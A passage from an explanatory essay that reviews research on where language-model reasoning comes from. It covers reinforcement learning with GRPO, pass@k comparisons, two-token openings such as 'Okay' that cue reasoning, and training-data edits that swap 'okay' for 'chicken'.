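Ordinary language models aren't trained on formal data first, so these experiments can show only that a network could acquire useful mechanisms without meaning, not that commercial models did. Commercial models' training text does include code, algebra and tables, which might have a similar effect. But when Stern and colleagues trained a network on code first, this didn't improve its prediction of text.

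The middle version of the semantic account is difficult to test this way because a network needs text before it can answer any question in English, and its score then reflects both stages of training. The best evidence comes from the stack experiments, where initial training on formal data added a few points to a much larger ability that the model acquired from text and practice questions. That gain casts doubt on the strong version, but most of the model's reasoning could still rest on meaning learned from text. The results are also consistent with Rothschild's claim that only systems with extensive language training reason well across domains, since none of the networks trained on formal data alone did so.

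## Editing the training data, and what reinforcement learning adds

In those experiments, formal training came before training on text. Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning (RL) after training on text, and RL is comparable to formal training because a reward for a correct answer carries no information about what words mean. If RL creates the ability to reason, meaning learned from text can't be its main source, but if RL only makes existing reasoning more likely, the ability must come from earlier training.

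### Rewards for correct answers

This kind of RL needs problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that have to pass tests. The model writes a solution, the software gives it a reward r of 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model to raise its average reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and solution i enters the update with the weight

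Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the incorrect ones less probable. The reward doesn't indicate which steps were good.

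Many researchers believe that models can discover new ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning (RL), much as game-playing programs discovered new strategies in Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 paper for the view that models develop habits such as reflecting on and refining their work. But finding these habits after RL doesn't show that the models lacked them before.

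### One attempt and hundreds of attempts

To check, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL and gave both versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

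The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version after 128 attempts.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only A.

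Lucky guesses could also have helped the base models, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce, and sometimes makes it lose the ability to produce rare ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

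This is good evidence about the models and benchmarks tested, but a solution can be more or less "within reach". Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. RL would have added no new kind of step, but for practical purposes the model could now prove something it couldn't prove before.

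### Problems the model never solves

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which RL encouraged correct reasoning when the researchers considered the steps as well as the final answer. It also cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve.

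Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary RL might fail to do this. If every solution in a group is wrong, the average reward is 0, so every solution has a weight of 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL is therefore least able to use problems just beyond the model's ability.

They addressed this by adding a few examples from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability. They then chose 20 problems near that limit, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all. The model learned from the teacher's solutions to these problems before ordinary RL resumed.

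Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. So the limit can rise, but in this experiment the new reasoning came from the teacher's solutions, and RL made the model use it more reliably. That fits the procedure account better than the idea that rewards alone create reasoning. At least three of the five models had already been post-trained, so the result is only partly about base models.

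### Two tokens at the start of an answer

If a base model can already reason, a small prompt might be enough to make it do so. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this with an unusually small prompt in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They mainly used Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

Their prompt ended without a full stop, so the model usually began by adding one, followed by either a blank line or just a line break. Half of its correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues supplied the full stop and blank line, which together form one token, added a second token, "Okay", and let the model write the rest. This raised its accuracy from 42% to 78%. A version the developers had trained with RL scored 75%.

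For example, one problem was to find the number of students in a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. When the model's reply began with "Answer", it immediately wrote 1002. When the reply began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got the correct answer, 1251.

Wang and colleagues found the opening without using the problems' correct answers. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most often. For Qwen3-14B, the same method chose "Alright" followed by a comma. These are the accuracies of both models, with RL applied directly to the base model.

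| Benchmark | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo after RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

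For Qwen, the cue matched RL on mathematics but slightly hurt programming. For Olmo, it matched or beat RL on the easier mathematics problems, but RL stayed ahead on the harder competitions, AMC and AIME. AMC has only 40 problems and AIME only 30, but RL led by 12 points on AIME 2024 and by 7 on AIME 2025. The cue therefore doesn't explain everything RL added to Olmo.

The cue made Olmo's answers longer, from 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's, and those answers were less accurate than answers with no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, the answers with the cue were more accurate from 1,000 tokens onward. Five random pairs of tokens scored between 27% and 42%. The opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully" states a sensible plan, but it scored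 67%, 11 points below "Okay".

### Whether RL changes the opening or the rest

The probability that a model writes a particular answer to a problem x is the product of two factors. If c is the opening and y is the continuation, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

RL could raise accuracy by making good openings more likely or by improving what the model writes after a given opening. Supplying the opening does not change p(y | x, c), the probability of continuation y given prompt x and opening c, so it shows how accurate the model's existing continuations are.

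A model's overall accuracy is its accuracy after each opening, weighted by how often it writes that opening. Without a cue, Olmo began 29% of its answers with a full stop and a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a full stop and a single line break, and 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% were correct 45.6% of the time. Together these give

0.29 × 71.6% + 0.56 × 24.8% + 0.15 × 45.6% ≈ 41.5%.

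If the model always chose the blank line and its continuations stayed the same, accuracy would be about 72%. Supplying only the full stop and blank line gave 76.6%, partly because the model then almost always wrote "Okay".

RL seems to have changed mainly the openings of the models' responses. Wang and colleagues ran their own RL on both base models for 300 steps. The probability of the two-token cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the models' predictions before and after RL differed most at the first two tokens and very little after that.

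They also had one version of Olmo write the opening and the other write the rest.

| Opening | Rest of the answer | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The base model did as well as the RL-trained model when it continued the RL-trained model's openings (77.7%), while the RL-trained model gained almost nothing from continuing the base model's openings (43.7%). The 43.7% may understate the RL-trained model's ability, because the switch came just after the first blank line. If the base model had already given a short answer without a blank line, there was probably nothing left to continue. The 77.7% isn't affected by this, and it is strong evidence that the base model already had what it needed to solve these problems.

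In further RL runs, Wang and colleagues supplied the cue from the start. Accuracy began at the level ordinary RL reached after about 100 steps for Olmo and 50 for Qwen, and more training added little. They also cite a 2026 study in which randomly assigned rewards improved some models' reasoning. That result is much easier to explain if training can strengthen habits the models already have than if models learn to reason from the rewards.

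The advantage of RL can also depend on the wording of the prompt. After RL, a larger Olmo model scored 90% with the prompt used in training but 54% with a different one. Supplying the cue raised the second score to 92%. The model could still solve most of the problems, but it had learned to start properly only with the training prompt.

These findings don't extend to every model or every kind of post-training. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best cues added only two or three points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which usually wrote out its solutions without one. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through several stages of post-training, scored 96.5% on MATH-500, far above the base model with its cue. Small differences between predictions could add up over thousands of tokens, which might explain why RL still did better on the hardest problems.

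### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

"Okay" isn't an instruction to reason, but Wang and colleagues found a likely explanation for its effect in Olmo's mid-training data. The data included about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces (long worked solutions written by other models), and 83% of them began with "Okay".

To test whether this association caused the effect, they took the model from the end of pretraining and repeated part of its mid-training three times, using 10 billion tokens each time. The first run used the original data. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. For the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a large set of short question-and-answer texts. The data order and random seed stayed the same.

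| Opening after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | "Okay" also paired with questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cue supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

Given an algebra problem and an answer that began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After training on data with the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" for a bird or food in ordinary sentences. When the researchers applied the replacement to the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, accuracy after "Chicken" reached 77%, compared with 18% without the edit.

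The model scored 0.2% in the last column because it had learned that "Okay" introduces a question. It wrote a new question and answered that instead. It had not lost its ability to reason, since it scored 40.1% after "Chicken".

After the researchers removed "okay" from the data, the model became extremely unlikely to open with it, but the word still improved accuracy when they supplied it. It had already done so before mid-training began, so the model had probably learned part of the association from its pretraining text.

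The replacement also raised accuracy without any cue from 13.8% to 23.3%, and the model began more of its answers with a solution. Wang and colleagues haven't established why. These side effects make the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret, but they can't explain an increase from 2.4% to 37.2%, or a fall to 0.2% for only one word. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced "alright" with "duck", and when they made similar edits to the training data of SmolLM3-3B, another open model.

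In a related test of prompt instructions, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as the 15% for "Think step by step". This result is weaker than the one for "chicken" because the normal instruction had little effect before the edit, when accuracy with it was only 12%.

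### What the edits mean for the semantic account

The edits show that a word can trigger reasoning because of where it appears in the training data, regardless of its usual meaning. This is evidence against a simple form of the semantic account, which holds that "think step by step" works because the model understands it as advice.

However, distributional semantics weakens the contrast between meaning and association, because it ties a word's meaning to the contexts in which it appears. Replacing "okay" with "chicken" everywhere puts "chicken" in the contexts of "okay" and so gives it a second meaning, just as "bank" has two. If English speakers started saying "chicken" whenever they now say "okay", it would soon mean "okay". The experiment shows that a word's form is arbitrary, as it is in human language.

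The results for "Hmm" also suggest that a word's use in ordinary text matters. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the 149,000 traces, but on the original data it worked almost as well as "Okay" (30.4% compared with 31.9%). The model could have learned the word's effect from ordinary text, where "Hmm" often comes before someone thinks aloud. It could also have learned it from the middle of the traces, where the word seems to be common.

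A more important limitation is that the edits changed only what starts the reasoning. Once the model has begun to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it still has to find the common terms and combine them. It could do this with learned relations between algebraic ideas, a general rule, or a method copied from other solutions, and Wang and colleagues didn't test which. The procedure account has the best support here, because answers that began with "Okay" resembled the traces in style. Of these answers, 97% contained phrases for checking the work, compared with 5% of answers that began with "To". The model's internal activity also became more like its activity on the traces. But neither kind of similarity shows how the model gets from one step to the next.

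The traces also limit what the experiment can show about ordinary text. Their sources included QwQ and Gemini, so Olmo had already been trained on the output of reasoning models before its own RL began. A finding that such a base model can reason is therefore not evidence that ordinary text is enough. The benefit the cue gave before mid-training is better evidence, but that benefit grew during mid-training, when the model was trained on the traces. A direct test would compare models mid-trained with and without the traces. Another would keep the traces but consistently replace their mathematical words, to see whether the model's reasoning depends on those words' usual meanings.

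### Balancing facts and worked reasoning

Leaving out the traces would also make room for other text, so the comparison depends on what replaces them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), using an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation leads from one entity to another. A single-fact example gave a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network had to apply only the first. A reasoning trace applied all the relations in order and stated the entity reached at each step.

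Every fact appeared in the single-fact examples, but only some appeared in traces. The test used chains that needed at least one of the other facts. The training loss was

β × (loss on single facts) + (1 − β) × (average loss per step on traces),

so β = 1 meant training on single facts alone and β = 0 on traces alone.

A mixture of traces and single facts could work better than either alone. The traces taught the network how to continue a chain, and the single facts gave it information that the traces left out. Ye and colleagues found that a network answering without written steps couldn't use isolated facts in the second hop. But Huang and colleagues' networks wrote down each intermediate entity, and could then use facts in a chain even if they had only seen those facts in isolation.

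Longer chains generally called for a larger share of single facts. Huang and colleagues attribute this to longer traces giving more practice in combining facts but using more of the training budget, which makes it more important to cover the facts efficiently. Leaving more facts out of the traces generally called for a larger share of traces. They derived both trends mathematically for a simplified transformer, although the experiments had a few exceptions. They also report that, in two natural-language tests, one of them on mathematical pretraining, the best mixture depended on the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data.

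These results suggest that models learn relations from text and practise following them through worked examples, so the semantic and procedure accounts could both be partly right. But the experiment's design was part of the reason traces were needed. The single-fact examples required only the first step, so without traces the network had no practice in finding the next relation in the list. Prystawski and colleagues' transformers learned to chain relations without any worked arguments, because they had to predict every variable in a sample.

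The timing of reasoning examples may matter too. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Akter and others in which adding these examples during pretraining brought benefits that adding them in post-training instead couldn't fully match. If that holds for commercial models, the line between learning from text and learning to reason later depends partly on when developers introduce their data.

### Training regime and model size

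Comparisons of finished models seem to show that training matters far more than size. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After pressing buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, the player had to say which one favoured red. People and the best models both succeeded about 61% of the time, while a perfect player would have succeeded 68% of the time.

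Across 19 open models, training regime accounted for 86% of the variation in success and model size for 9%. Together they accounted for 89%, so size added just 3 percentage points once the regime was known.

But the "regimes" in this study differ both in how models were trained and in how much working they could write. Guiomar and colleagues' "base" group contained models that had to answer with a single token, including many with post-training. A second group could write up to 500 tokens, and a third consisted of models trained for extended reasoning. The amount of working matters by itself. Switching eight models with adjustable reasoning from low to high effort, with no change in training, reduced the losses caused by misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced those caused by pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points.

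It is also hard to stop models from reasoning when they are supposed to answer without it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models often write out their reasoning when asked for the answer alone. The most accurate model in the study did so for four out of five mathematics answers. As a result, in about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from a chain of thought. Forcing an immediate answer avoids the problem but can change how some models respond.

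Model size matters more on other tasks. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which a character believes something untrue. The number of parameters was the only significant predictor of accuracy, which rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase. The amount of training text and post-training on instructions had no significant effect. This is consistent with the button game results, because learning to follow instructions is different from learning to write long chains of thought.

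Testing one model after each stage of its training separates the factors better than comparing different models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) did this for choices between risky options, using open models with conversational and reasoning versions. It found no systematic effect of RL or preference training, and suggests that the two versions diverged mainly in the earlier stage, when they learned to imitate example answers. That would fit the procedure account, although choosing between risky options may depend on different abilities than proofs do.
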